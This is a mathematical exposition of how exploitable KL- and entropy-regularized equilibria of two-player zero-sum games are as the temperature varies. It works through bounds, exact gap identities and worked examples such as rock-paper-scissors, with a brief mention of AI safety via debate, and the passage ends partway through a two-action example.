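# How exploitable KL-regularized equilibria of zero-sum games are, as a function of regularization strength

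## What a KL-regularized game is and how exploitability measures its error

A KL-regularized zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player is penalized for straying from a fixed reference policy. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one policy is from another. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, which learning algorithms find more easily than an equilibrium of the original game. But the penalty also moves the equilibrium, so a player who follows it usually has a weakness that a well-informed opponent could use, and exploitability is the size of that weakness. Economists have studied equilibria of this kind since the 1990s as a model of people who make mistakes. Machine-learning researchers now use the same penalty to train programs for poker and Stratego, and to fine-tune language models.

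### The game without the penalty

In a matrix game, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice, and player 2 pays player 1 the number where the two cross. Whatever one player gains the other loses, which is what "zero-sum" means. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has this matrix A:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
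| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who notices, so players do better to randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. When player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y, player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of A weighted by the probability that the players choose the corresponding actions. A best response to y is a strategy x that maximizes this payoff. At least one best response is a single action, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

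Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every such game has a value, v. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v on average. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Sagnol and Borndörfer (2013), in *Lecture #2 Notes*, prove that in a matrix game the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that secure the value. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0 because it treats the two players alike. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Nash Equilibrium and Zero-Sum Games* (2025) verify that it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each action with probability one third, because rock, paper and scissors all earn exactly 0 against that mix and so no deviation gains anything. Some games have many equilibria. For example, if every entry of the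 matrix is the same, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

The same definitions apply, at least in principle, to games with several moves. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) explains that each row of the matrix can stand for a complete plan that fixes a player's move in every situation that might come up. The matrix then becomes enormous.

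### The penalty and the equilibrium it creates

The KL divergence of a strategy x from a reference policy ρ is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation taken under x:

KL(x‖ρ) = Σₐ x(a) · log( x(a) / ρ(a) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 when x and ρ are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if x plays an action that ρ never plays. Suppose the reference plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The divergence from it is 0.057 nats for an even mix of the three actions and log 4, or about 1.39 nats, for always playing paper. If a player always plays one action, the divergence is minus the log of that action's reference probability, which is called the action's surprise.

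The regularized game replaces the payoff xᵀAy with

f(x, y) = xᵀAy − τ·KL(x‖ρ₁) + τ·KL(y‖ρ₂)

Player 1 still wants this number to be large and player 2 still wants it to be small. Player 2's penalty has a plus sign because increasing the number hurts player 2. The weight τ is called the temperature, and a larger τ means stronger regularization. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective to fine-tune language models. In that game, an action is a whole response to a prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other.

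To find player 1's best response in the regularized game, hold y fixed and write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a against it. Player 1 then has to maximize Σ x(a)u(a) − τ Σ x(a) log(x(a)/ρ₁(a)) over all probability distributions x. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must change nothing, so u(a) − τ log(x(a)/ρ₁(a)) has to be the same number for every action. Solving for x(a) gives

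x\*(a) = ρ₁(a) · exp(u(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. So each action gets its reference probability times the exponential of its payoff over the temperature, a form known as a softmax. Player 2's strategy has the same shape with a minus sign in the exponent.

Substituting the formula into the objective shows that its value for any strategy x of player 1 is τ log Z − τ·KL(x‖x\*). The best response x\* is therefore unique, and any other strategy falls short by exactly τ times its KL divergence from x\*. The proofs in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) rely on this identity, with the penalty weight written as 1/η.

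In a zero-sum game, unique best responses imply that there is at most one equilibrium, which is not true of games in general. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria of the regularized game. Swapping strategies between equilibria of a zero-sum game gives another equilibrium, so x′ is also a best response to y. But y has only one best response, so x′ = x, and the same argument gives y′ = y. Munos and colleagues prove existence and uniqueness for their preference game, and Sokota and colleagues obtain uniqueness for a wider class of games and penalties.

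The temperature sets how much a payoff advantage counts. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives

x\*(a) / x\*(a′) = [ ρ₁(a) / ρ₁(a′) ] · exp( (u(a) − u(a′)) / τ )

If one action's payoff is 1 higher than another's, the odds of playing it over the other are 2.7 times the reference odds at τ = 1 and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.1. As τ grows, the players' strategies approach their references. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the player never chooses it at any τ, however high its payoff.

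Because u depends on the opponent's strategy, the two softmax formulas have to be solved together, usually by iteration. In rock-paper-scissors with the rock-heavy reference from above for both players, the equilibrium at τ = 1 is 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors, which is still close to the reference. At τ = 0.1 it is 34% rock, 35% paper and 31% scissors. Paper is now the most likely move because it beats rock, which the reference still pulls both players towards.

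### Entropy regularization and the quantal response equilibrium

Much of the literature rewards entropy and has no explicit reference policy, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference. If ρ gives each of n actions probability 1/n, then KL(x‖ρ) = log n − H(x), where H(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a) is the entropy of x, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Because log n is constant, subtracting τ KL(x‖ρ) from a player's payoff leads to the same choices as adding τH(x). *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) uses the entropy form.

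Its solution is the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE). McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to explain how people play laboratory games. Their players choose better actions more often, but not always the best one, and each player expects the others to err in the same way. In a QRE, these expectations match the behavior they produce. The logit version makes choice probabilities proportional to exp(λ·payoff). Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call λ the precision, and it equals 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit QRE approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria as the errors shrink to zero, but this result does not show how far the QRE is from a Nash equilibrium at a particular temperature.

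A uniform reference does no harm in rock-paper-scissors, because the Nash equilibrium is itself uniform. It would pull players away from equilibrium in a small game used in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026). Two players each choose heads or tails; player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both play heads two thirds of the time. An entropy bonus favors an even split, and at high temperatures it keeps each player's probability of heads near one half.

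### Exploitability and the duality gap

The exploitability of a strategy is what it gives up, relative to the value of the game, when the opponent plays a best response in the original game, with the penalties taken away:

- for player 1's strategy x: v − min over y′ of xᵀAy′
- for player 2's strategy y: max over x′ of x′ᵀAy − v

Neither number can be negative, and each is 0 exactly when the corresponding strategy secures the value of the game. Their sum is the duality gap of the pair. The value cancels in this sum, leaving max x′ᵀAy − min xᵀAy′, so one can compute the gap from two best responses without solving the game. A gap of 0 means the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

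Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, while player 2 plays all three equally. The expected payoff is 0, which is the value of the game, so the average result doesn't reveal player 1's error. But player 2 could switch to paper, which beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and otherwise draws. Player 1 would then lose 1/4 per round on average, the most that any reply can inflict. Player 1's exploitability is therefore 1/4, player 2's is 0, and the duality gap is 1/4. Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply, even if the actual opponent never plays it.

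The same calculation gives the error of the regularized equilibria above. With the rock-heavy reference, each player's exploitability is about 0.24 at τ = 1, only slightly below the 0.25 from playing the reference itself, and about 0.03 at τ = 0.1. In both cases the duality gap is twice each player's exploitability, because the two players are equally exploitable.

Exploitability is measured relative to the game's value, which is 2/3 in the heads-or-tails game. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, their expected payoff is at least 1/2 against any opponent. This worst-case payoff is positive but 1/6 below the value, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/6.

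Papers define exploitability differently, so their published figures may not be directly comparable. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *ApproxED* (2023) define it as the sum over both players, which is the duality gap. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication study of game-playing algorithms, calls that sum NashConv and defines exploitability as half of it. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. Kubicek and colleagues define exploitability for one player relative to the game's value, although their proof about pairs of strategies uses the sum. For the rock-heavy player and the even mixer, the sum is 1/4 and the average is 1/8.

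Payoff scale causes a second mismatch. Only the ratio of payoff to temperature enters the softmax formula, so a temperature of 0.1 means little without the payoff scale. Doubling both τ and every payoff leaves the equilibrium unchanged but doubles its exploitability. Munos and colleagues use payoffs between 0 and 1, while Cen and colleagues test their algorithms on random matrices with entries between −1 and 1, where the same τ is half as large relative to the range. Poker results are often given in milliblinds per hand, which are thousandths of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets.

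### Why people regularize, and why the number of actions matters

A unique equilibrium gives a learning algorithm a single target, and the penalty helps the algorithm converge to it. Sokota and colleagues point out that plain gradient play diverges or cycles without regularization, whereas their method, magnetic mirror descent, converges exponentially fast with it. One reason Munos and colleagues give for the penalty is that designers may want a policy that stays close to one they already trust. But the penalty also changes the game, so training moves toward the equilibrium of the altered game, and exploitability in the original game measures the resulting error.

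For AI safety, this error matters most in debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents, here language models, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent maximizes its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, based on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This hope does not automatically extend to the regularized equilibrium that training with a KL penalty would seek. A player in rock-paper-scissors has three actions, but a debater's action is a whole text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The simplest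 general guarantee, which appears in *The Harder Path* (2026), depends on the number of actions, bounding the duality gap by at most τ(log m + log n) for players with m and n actions.

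## A bound that holds in every game: temperature times the log of the action count

The bound τ(log m + log n) holds for every payoff matrix when both references are uniform. Each player's strategy in the regularized equilibrium maximizes payoff minus KL penalty, so switching to another strategy can raise the player's payoff in the original game by at most the increase in the penalty. With m actions and a uniform reference, the penalty is never more than τ log m.

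### The proof

Let (x\*, y\*) be the regularized equilibrium. Against y\*, player 1's strategy x\* maximizes payoff minus penalty, so for any other strategy x′

x′ᵀAy\* − τ·KL(x′‖ρ₁) ≤ x\*ᵀAy\* − τ·KL(x\*‖ρ₁)

Player 2's penalty is the same on both sides and drops out. Rearranging gives

x′ᵀAy\* − x\*ᵀAy\* ≤ τ·[ KL(x′‖ρ₁) − KL(x\*‖ρ₁) ]

The left side is what player 1 gains in the original game by switching to x′, and the right side is τ times the resulting increase in KL.

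Now let x′ be a best response to y\* in the original game. At least one best response is a single action, and the KL divergence of a single action is its surprise, which is log m under a uniform reference. The other term, KL(x\*‖ρ₁), is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the right side. Player 1 therefore gains at most τ log m by deviating, and the same argument shows that player 2 gains at most τ log n. When we add the two gains, the equilibrium payoff x\*ᵀAy\* cancels and leaves the duality gap:

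max x′ᵀAy\* − min x\*ᵀAy′ ≤ τ(log m + log n)

The bound does not depend on the payoffs. Halving the temperature halves the bound, while squaring each player's number of actions only doubles it. In one test, Cen and colleagues give each player 100 actions and set τ = 0.01, which makes the bound 0.092. With a million actions each, it would be 0.28.

The bound is useful only when τ(log m + log n) is smaller than the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the payoff matrix, because the duality gap can never exceed that difference. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a million actions per player, the bound stops being useful once τ reaches 0.036.

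Keeping the KL terms that the proof dropped gives a tighter bound. With a uniform reference, log m − KL(x\*‖ρ₁) is the entropy H(x\*), so the duality gap is at most τ(H(x\*) + H(y\*)). This is much smaller than τ(log m + log n) when both players' equilibrium strategies are nearly deterministic.

### Choosing the temperature when the solver stops early

To guarantee a duality gap of at most ε, it is enough to set τ = ε/(log m + log n) and solve the regularized game exactly. Cen and colleagues use a temperature four times lower:

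τ = (ε/4) / (log m + log n)

Half of this caution allows for an inexact solution. Their algorithms run for a finite number of steps and return a pair of strategies close to the regularized equilibrium. The players could still gain up to ε/2 combined by changing strategies in the regularized game, with penalties counted. That leaves ε/2 for the error the penalty causes.

The remaining factor of two comes from a simple but loose estimate of that error. At the chosen temperature, the penalties change the payoff of any pair of strategies by at most ε/4. A duality gap is the difference between two payoffs, so Cen and colleagues allow for a change of ε/4 in each, or ε/2 in total. Treating the two payoffs together is more accurate. For any strategies x and y and any deviations x′ and y′, the difference x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy′ equals the same difference in the regularized game plus

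τ[H(x) + H(y)] − τ[H(x′) + H(y′)]

Entropy is never negative, so this correction is at most τ(log m + log n). At the paper's temperature this bound equals ε/4, and doubling τ would have kept the same guarantee.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, use the sharper estimate. They show that the duality gap of any pair of strategies is at most its gap in the regularized game plus 2τ log m, where m is the larger of the two action counts. They call 2τ log m the smoothing bias and report experiments in which it persists. Their analysis corresponds to τ = ε/(4 log m). When both players have m actions, this is twice the value Cen and colleagues choose.

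How much a low temperature slows convergence depends on what the players can observe. Cen and colleagues study players who see the exact expected payoff of every action, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. The players that Chen and colleagues study see only the payoff of the action they just took, and a softmax player at low temperature hardly ever tries an action that looks bad. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the analysis guarantees only that each action has probability at least 1/((m − 1)exp(2/τ) + 1), which is about 10⁻²⁴ for two actions and ε = 0.1. The number of rounds in their guarantee therefore grows exponentially in 1/ε. Mixing some uniformly random play into the softmax reduces the growth to roughly ε⁻⁸.

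### The exact size of the gap

The softmax formula gives the duality gap exactly. Write u(a) for player 1's expected payoff from action a against y\*. At equilibrium x\*(a) = ρ₁(a)·exp(u(a)/τ)/Z, and taking logarithms gives

u(a) = τ·log( x\*(a)/ρ₁(a) ) + τ·log Z

So the action with the highest payoff is also the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference. Player 1's expected payoff is the average of u(a) under x\*. The average of the log-ratio under x\* is KL(x\*‖ρ₁), by definition. Subtracting the average payoff from the highest one removes τ log Z and leaves player 1's gain from deviating:

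τ·[ maxₐ log( x\*(a)/ρ₁(a) ) − KL(x\*‖ρ₁) ]

Player 2's gain has the same form, with y\* and ρ₂. The duality gap is the sum of the two gains if both references give every action a positive probability.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, prove this identity for uniform references. They believe they were the first to measure exactly how far a quantal response equilibrium is from a Nash equilibrium. Their result covers any number of players, each with their own temperature, and games that aren't zero-sum, because the derivation uses only one player's softmax formula at a time. For a non-uniform reference, the log-ratio replaces the log-probability.

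The earlier heads-or-tails game can be used to check the identity. With uniform references and τ = 1, player 1 plays heads 47.8% of the time and player 2 plays heads 63.8% of the time. For player 2, the largest log-ratio is log(0.638/0.5) = 0.2432 and the KL divergence is 0.0384, a difference of 0.2048. The same calculation for player 1 gives 0.0416, so by the identity, the duality gap is 0.2048 + 0.0416 = 0.2464. Computing the gap directly from best responses gives the same value. The best reply to player 2 earns 0.7247 and the best reply to player 1 holds the payoff to 0.4783.

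Each term of the identity is what one player could gain by switching strategies, measured from the equilibrium payoff of 0.683. Player 1's term is 0.0416. Exploitability is measured from the value of the game, 2/3, and is 0.1884 for player 1 and 0.0580 for player 2. The two terms have the same sum as the two exploitabilities but differ from them individually. In this game, player 1 has less to gain from switching than player 2 but has the more exploitable strategy.

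The identity also shows that the error is zero exactly when both players play their references. The largest log-ratio can equal the average only if the ratio is the same for every action, and that ratio must be 1 because probabilities add up to 1. Hussain and colleagues point out one direction of this, that a uniform QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium. In the other direction, if the references give every action positive probability but are not a Nash equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium has a positive duality gap at every positive temperature.

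### References that are not uniform

For a general reference, the same identity gives a bound in terms of surprise. The largest log-ratio belongs to player 1's best response, which we can call a. Because x\*(a) is at most 1, log(x\*(a)/ρ₁(a)) is at most −log ρ₁(a), the surprise of that action. Dropping the KL term, which can only lower the gap, gives

duality gap ≤ τ·[ surprise of player 1's best response + surprise of player 2's best response ]

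Each best response here is a reply to the other player's equilibrium strategy. If several actions tie for best, we can use the one that is most probable under the reference. Using the reference's total probability on good replies can tighten the bound further.

With a uniform reference, every action has surprise log m, which recovers the original bound. Any other reference gives at least one action a probability below 1/m, and so a surprise above log m. A non-uniform reference therefore tightens the bound if it gives the best response a probability above 1/m, and loosens it if that probability is below 1/m. Someone who doesn't know the equilibrium has to allow for the worst case, in which the best response is the action with the lowest reference probability.

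The rock-heavy reference for rock-paper-scissors illustrates the harmful case. The best response to the resulting equilibrium is paper, which has surprise log 4 = 1.39, compared with log 3 = 1.10 under a uniform reference. The table compares the surprise bound with the actual gap in this game and in heads-or-tails.

| Game and references | τ | Duality gap | Surprise bound | Largest gap the payoffs allow |
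|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, rock-heavy | 1 | 0.47 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, rock-heavy | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Heads-or-tails, uniform | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Heads-or-tails, uniform | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2 |

The bound in the first row is vacuous, and the others are three to six times the actual gap. The bound is loose because the derivation drops two terms, the KL divergence and the log of the best response's equilibrium probability. When one is close to zero, the other tends to be large. If the player almost always plays the best response, its log-probability is close to 0, but the KL divergence is close to the negative log of that action's reference probability, and almost nothing is left to gain. For two actions and a uniform reference, a player's gain never exceeds 0.28τ, while the bound is 0.69τ. Larger games can come closer to the bound.

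### When the reference omits an action

If the reference gives an action zero probability, the action's surprise is infinite, and so is the bound whenever that action is the only best response. The player never uses the omitted action at any positive temperature, so lowering τ brings the players closer to an equilibrium of the game without that action. If the player cannot secure the original game's value with the remaining actions, the player stays exploitable however low the temperature is.

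Even if the actions in a player's reference are enough to secure the game's value, the opponent may stay exploitable. For example, suppose player 1 has a safe action that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 3 or −1, depending on which of two actions player 2 chooses. The value of this game is 0, and player 1 can secure it with the safe action alone. But if player 1's reference omits the risky action, player 2 never faces it and has no reason to leave a uniform reference. The risky action would earn 1 on average against that uniform strategy, so player 2's exploitability is 1 at every temperature.

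Suppose player 1's reference in rock-paper-scissors is half rock and half scissors. Player 1 can then never play paper, and plays rock with some probability q and scissors with probability 1 − q. An opponent who always plays rock wins 1 − q per round on average, because rock draws with rock and beats scissors. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, and so wins 2q − 1 on average. The larger of these two amounts is smallest at q = 2/3, where both equal 1/3. The value of the full game is 0, so player 1's exploitability is at least 1/3 at every temperature.

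Player 2 becomes exploitable too, even with a reference that is uniform over all actions. In the regularized game, player 2 faces an opponent who never plays paper, so it can safely play rock often. As τ approaches 0, player 2's strategy approaches two thirds rock and one third paper. Against an opponent who always plays paper, that strategy loses 2/3 per round on average.

The duality gap therefore approaches 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 as the temperature falls. At very high temperatures, where both players stay close to their references, the gap is about 1/2. It is 0.80 at τ = 1 and 1.05 at τ = 0.1. In this example, lowering the temperature from a high level makes the pair of strategies more exploitable.

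If we apply the log-ratio identity only to the actions that the reference includes, it leaves out this error and gives the duality gap of the reduced game, which goes to zero as τ does.

An action that the reference plays rarely causes little error once the temperature is low enough, because its surprise grows only logarithmically as its probability shrinks. An action that the reference omits can cause the same error at every temperature. For example, if the reference plays paper once in a million times, paper's surprise is 13.8 nats. It contributes at most 0.14 to the bound at τ = 0.01, but up to 1.4 at τ = 0.1, which is most of the largest possible gap in rock-paper-scissors.

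### Where the idea comes from and how recent proofs use it

In optimization, the bound belongs to a technique that Yurii Nesterov published in 2005 for minimizing functions with sharp corners. The duality gap is such a function, because it contains a maximum over actions and has a corner wherever the best action changes. Gradient methods are slow on functions like this. Nesterov's technique replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and controls the error that this introduces. With a KL penalty, the smooth version of max u(a) is

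τ·log Z = τ·log Σₐ ρ(a)·exp(u(a)/τ)

τ log Z is never above the maximum payoff, since Z is a weighted average of the terms exp(u(a)/τ). Keeping only the best action's term in the sum shows that τ log Z is below the maximum by at most τ times the negative log of that action's reference probability. With a uniform reference and n actions, the approximation error is therefore at most τ log n, whatever the payoffs are.

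Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025), in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*, extend this approach to games in which each player prepares a quantum state and a referee measures the two states together to set the payoff. One of their algorithms smooths the duality gap, allots half of the permitted error to the smoothing, and then repeats with a smaller target. For the entropy penalty, they bound the duality gap of the regularized equilibrium in every such game by a constant times the temperature times (log d₁ + log d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the players' states. A state's dimension doubles with each added qubit, so the bound grows linearly with the number of qubits.

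McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit QRE approaches Nash equilibria as the temperature falls. Hussain and colleagues later used their own exact version of this result to set temperatures. Their method finds the player with the most to gain from deviating, lowers only that player's temperature, and repeats until learning no longer converges. They tested it on 500 randomly generated 15-player games in which each player interacted with two neighbors, and exploitability fell.

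*The Harder Path* uses the log bound to analyze players who learn from bandit feedback, where each sees only the payoff of the action just taken. The error after T rounds has two main parts. One is the duality gap of the regularized equilibrium, which is at most τ(log m + log n). The other is the distance between the players' current strategies and that equilibrium, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(τ√T). A lower temperature reduces the first part but increases the second. Balancing them requires τ to fall as T^(−1/4), and the total error then falls at the same rate. The paper also proves that no method in which the players learn independently can guarantee a faster rate if the strategies they actually play must converge. With ten actions per player, the guarantee reaches a typical duality gap of 0.1 only after about 1.4 billion rounds.

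One step in this proof is wrong as written, although the theorem is still true. The proof derives the log bound from the claim that the regularized equilibrium's duality gap is at most τ times its KL divergence from uniform play, summed over both players. This claim fails in a simple game. Suppose player 1 has two actions, one of which always gives a payoff τ higher than the other, and player 2's choice has no effect on the payoff. At equilibrium, player 1 plays the better action 73% of the time, so the duality gap is 0.27τ. The KL divergence of a 73–27 split from an even one is only 0.11 nats, and player 2 plays uniformly, which adds nothing to the gap or the divergence. The claimed upper bound is therefore 0.11τ, less than half the actual gap.

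The step gets worse as the temperature rises relative to the payoffs. Both players then move towards uniform play, and their KL divergence from it shrinks roughly as 1/τ². Multiplying by τ still leaves a quantity that goes to zero, while the actual duality gap approaches that of uniform play, which is usually positive. The correct inequality subtracts the KL divergence:

duality gap ≤ τ·[ log m + log n − KL(x\*‖uniform) − KL(y\*‖uniform) ]

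This is the entropy bound τ(H(x\*) + H(y\*)) written another way. It implies the same final bound, τ(log m + log n), which is the only part the rest of the proof uses.

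## Games that attain the bound and games that do far better

No bound on the duality gap of a regularized equilibrium that depends only on the temperature τ and the numbers of actions m and n can improve on τ(log m + log n) by more than a constant factor. Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* for entropy penalties, which correspond to uniform references. But the proof can use a different game at each temperature. In a fixed game, the gap may shrink exponentially as the temperature falls, or in proportion to τ with a constant well below log m + log n.

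### One good action among many

Nguyen and colleagues split the worst case into two problems with one player each. At the regularized equilibrium, player 1 faces a fixed list of expected payoffs, one for each action, and plays the softmax of that list. What player 1 could gain by deviating is the highest payoff on the list minus the softmax average, so it depends only on the list and the temperature. The same is true for player 2. If the players have m and n actions, the duality gap is therefore at most the largest gain possible with a list of m payoffs plus the largest possible with a list of n. Games with payoff u(a) − w(b), where a and b are the two players' actions, can reach this sum because neither player's choice affects how the other's actions compare, so we can choose the two lists separately.

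Suppose that one of n actions pays Δ more than each of the other n − 1. The softmax gives the good action probability

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−Δ/τ))

At Δ = τ log(n − 1), the bad actions together are exactly as likely as the good one, although each is much less likely on its own. The player therefore loses Δ half the time, an average loss of Δ/2, or ½τ log(n − 1). If both players face a list like this, the duality gap is close to half of the general bound when n is large.

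Other values of Δ give larger losses. The largest is τ·W((n − 1)/e), where W(z) is the number w that solves w·eʷ = z.

| Actions n | Largest possible gain, divided by τ | log n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 4.61 | 57% |
| 1 million | 10.5 | 13.8 | 76% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 223.8 | 230.3 | 97% |

With a uniform reference, no other list of n payoffs allows a larger gain. The gain equals τ(log p + H(x\*)) by the log-ratio identity, where p is the probability of the best action. For a given p, the entropy is highest when the other actions share the remaining probability equally, which is the case we just worked out. So the largest possible duality gap with uniform references is exactly τ·[W((m − 1)/e) + W((n − 1)/e)]. The general bound is almost exact for very large action sets.

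### The threshold below which the error collapses

The worst case requires Δ to shrink with the temperature. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) shows how the loss behaves when Δ stays fixed, which is quite different. A linear program minimizes a linear cost over the points that satisfy a set of linear constraints. A player who faces fixed payoffs is solving the simplest kind, in which the feasible points are the probability distributions over n actions. Roberto Cominetti and Jaime San Martín proved in 1994 that the solution with an entropy penalty approaches an optimal one exponentially fast in 1/τ, but their result holds in the limit and does not show how accurate the solution is at a given temperature.

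Weed's theorem supplies explicit constants. Let Δ be the cost difference between the best corner of the feasible region and the next best. Let R₁ be the largest sum of the variables at any feasible point, and let R_H be the largest difference in entropy between two feasible points. If τ ≤ Δ/(R₁ + R_H), then

error ≤ Δ·exp( (R₁ + R_H)/R₁ − Δ/(τR₁) )

For a player with n actions, R₁ = 1 and R_H = log n. The threshold temperature is then Δ/(1 + log n), and at any temperature τ below it, the player's loss is at most e·n·Δ·exp(−Δ/τ).

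The proof weighs two effects of playing bad actions. Let γ be the total probability of all actions that are not optimal. These actions cost at least Δγ. The general argument from the previous section also shows that the loss is at most τ times the entropy the player gains by not playing optimally. Moving probability γ away from the optimum adds at most h(γ) + γ log n to the entropy, where h(γ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. Together these give

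Δγ ≤ τ·[ h(γ) + γ log n ]

Since h(γ) is at most γ(1 + log(1/γ)), dividing by γ gives Δ/τ ≤ 1 + log n + log(1/γ), which rearranges to γ ≤ e·n·exp(−Δ/τ). Weed uses the loss divided by Δ in place of γ, which also covers actions that are worse than the best one by more than Δ. The condition on the temperature allows this substitution.

Weed shows that the theorem is close to the best possible, using the same example of one good action and n − 1 actions worse by Δ. If τ is at least Δ/log(εn), for some ε with εn above 1, the player loses at least (1 − ε)Δ. Below the theorem's threshold, the loss is at least one ninth of the upper bound. The table gives the loss for a million actions and Δ = 1, where that threshold is 0.0675.

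| τ | Actual loss | General bound τ log n | Weed's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.38 | does not apply |
| 0.072 | 0.48 | 0.99 | does not apply |
| 0.067 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.69 | 0.0056 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

At temperature τ = 0.1, the player does hardly better than someone who never plays the good action. Halving τ removes almost all of the loss but only halves the general bound.

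A single action that is almost as good as the best makes Δ tiny, which makes the theorem's threshold tiny too. If we add an action only 0.001 worse than the best, the theorem applies only below τ = 0.00007, although the new action can hardly hurt the player. Weed deals with this by counting every action within a chosen margin of the best as good. This adds the margin to the error, and Δ becomes the gap between the good actions and the rest. With a margin of 0.001, this version bounds the loss at τ = 0.05 by about 0.007.

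The threshold can be much lower for other linear programs. In the assignment problem, which matches n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost, Weed shows that τ must fall at least as fast as 1/n to keep the error small, even if every cost is 0 or 1. This result ended the hope that an entropy penalty at a moderate temperature would solve the problem in close to linear time.

### Strict pure equilibria

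Weed's theorem assumes fixed payoffs, but in a game each player's payoffs depend on what the other does, and both strategies change with the temperature. The argument still works if the game has a strict pure equilibrium, meaning one action for each player such that any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least some Δ > 0.

Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 depart from their equilibrium actions in the regularized game, and let v be the value of the original game. If player 1 switches to the equilibrium action, the payoff is at least v + Δq, because each departure by player 2 costs player 2 at least Δ. If player 2 switches instead, the payoff is at most v − Δp. The two switches together therefore gain at least Δ(p + q). The general argument limits the same combined gain to τ times the total entropy of the two strategies, so

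Δ(p + q) ≤ τ·[ H(x\*) + H(y\*) ]

This is the inequality from Weed's proof with a second player added, and the remaining steps are the same. If each player has n actions, p + q is at most 2e·n·exp(−Δ/τ). This bound is informative once τ is below Δ/(1 + log n), the same threshold as before. The duality gap is at most (p + q) times the range of the payoffs.

In a game with 100 actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and Δ = 0.5, this argument bounds the duality gap by 0.025 at τ = 0.05, compared with 0.46 from the general bound. At τ = 0.025, the two bounds are about 0.000001 and 0.23.

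### Mixed equilibria, where the error is proportional to the temperature

If the players have to randomize, there is usually no exponential regime. Every action that a player uses in a mixed Nash equilibrium earns the same payoff, so no margin separates the right probabilities from slightly wrong ones. A game with two actions per player shows what happens instead:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Left | Right |
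|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If player 2 plays left with probability y, top earns 3y − 1 and bottom earns 1 − 2y. These are equal at y = 0.4. The matrix is symmetric, so player 1 also plays top with probability 0.4, and the value of the game is 0.2.

Adding an entropy penalty pulls both players towards an even split. Player 1 will still play bottom 60% of the time only if bottom's payoff exceeds top's by τ log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405τ. The payoff difference between top and bottom is 5y − 2, where y is player 2's probability of left, so y must fall from 0.4 by about 0.081τ to offset the penalty on player 1. By the same reasoning, player 1's probability of top rises by about 0.081τ to offset the penalty on player 2.

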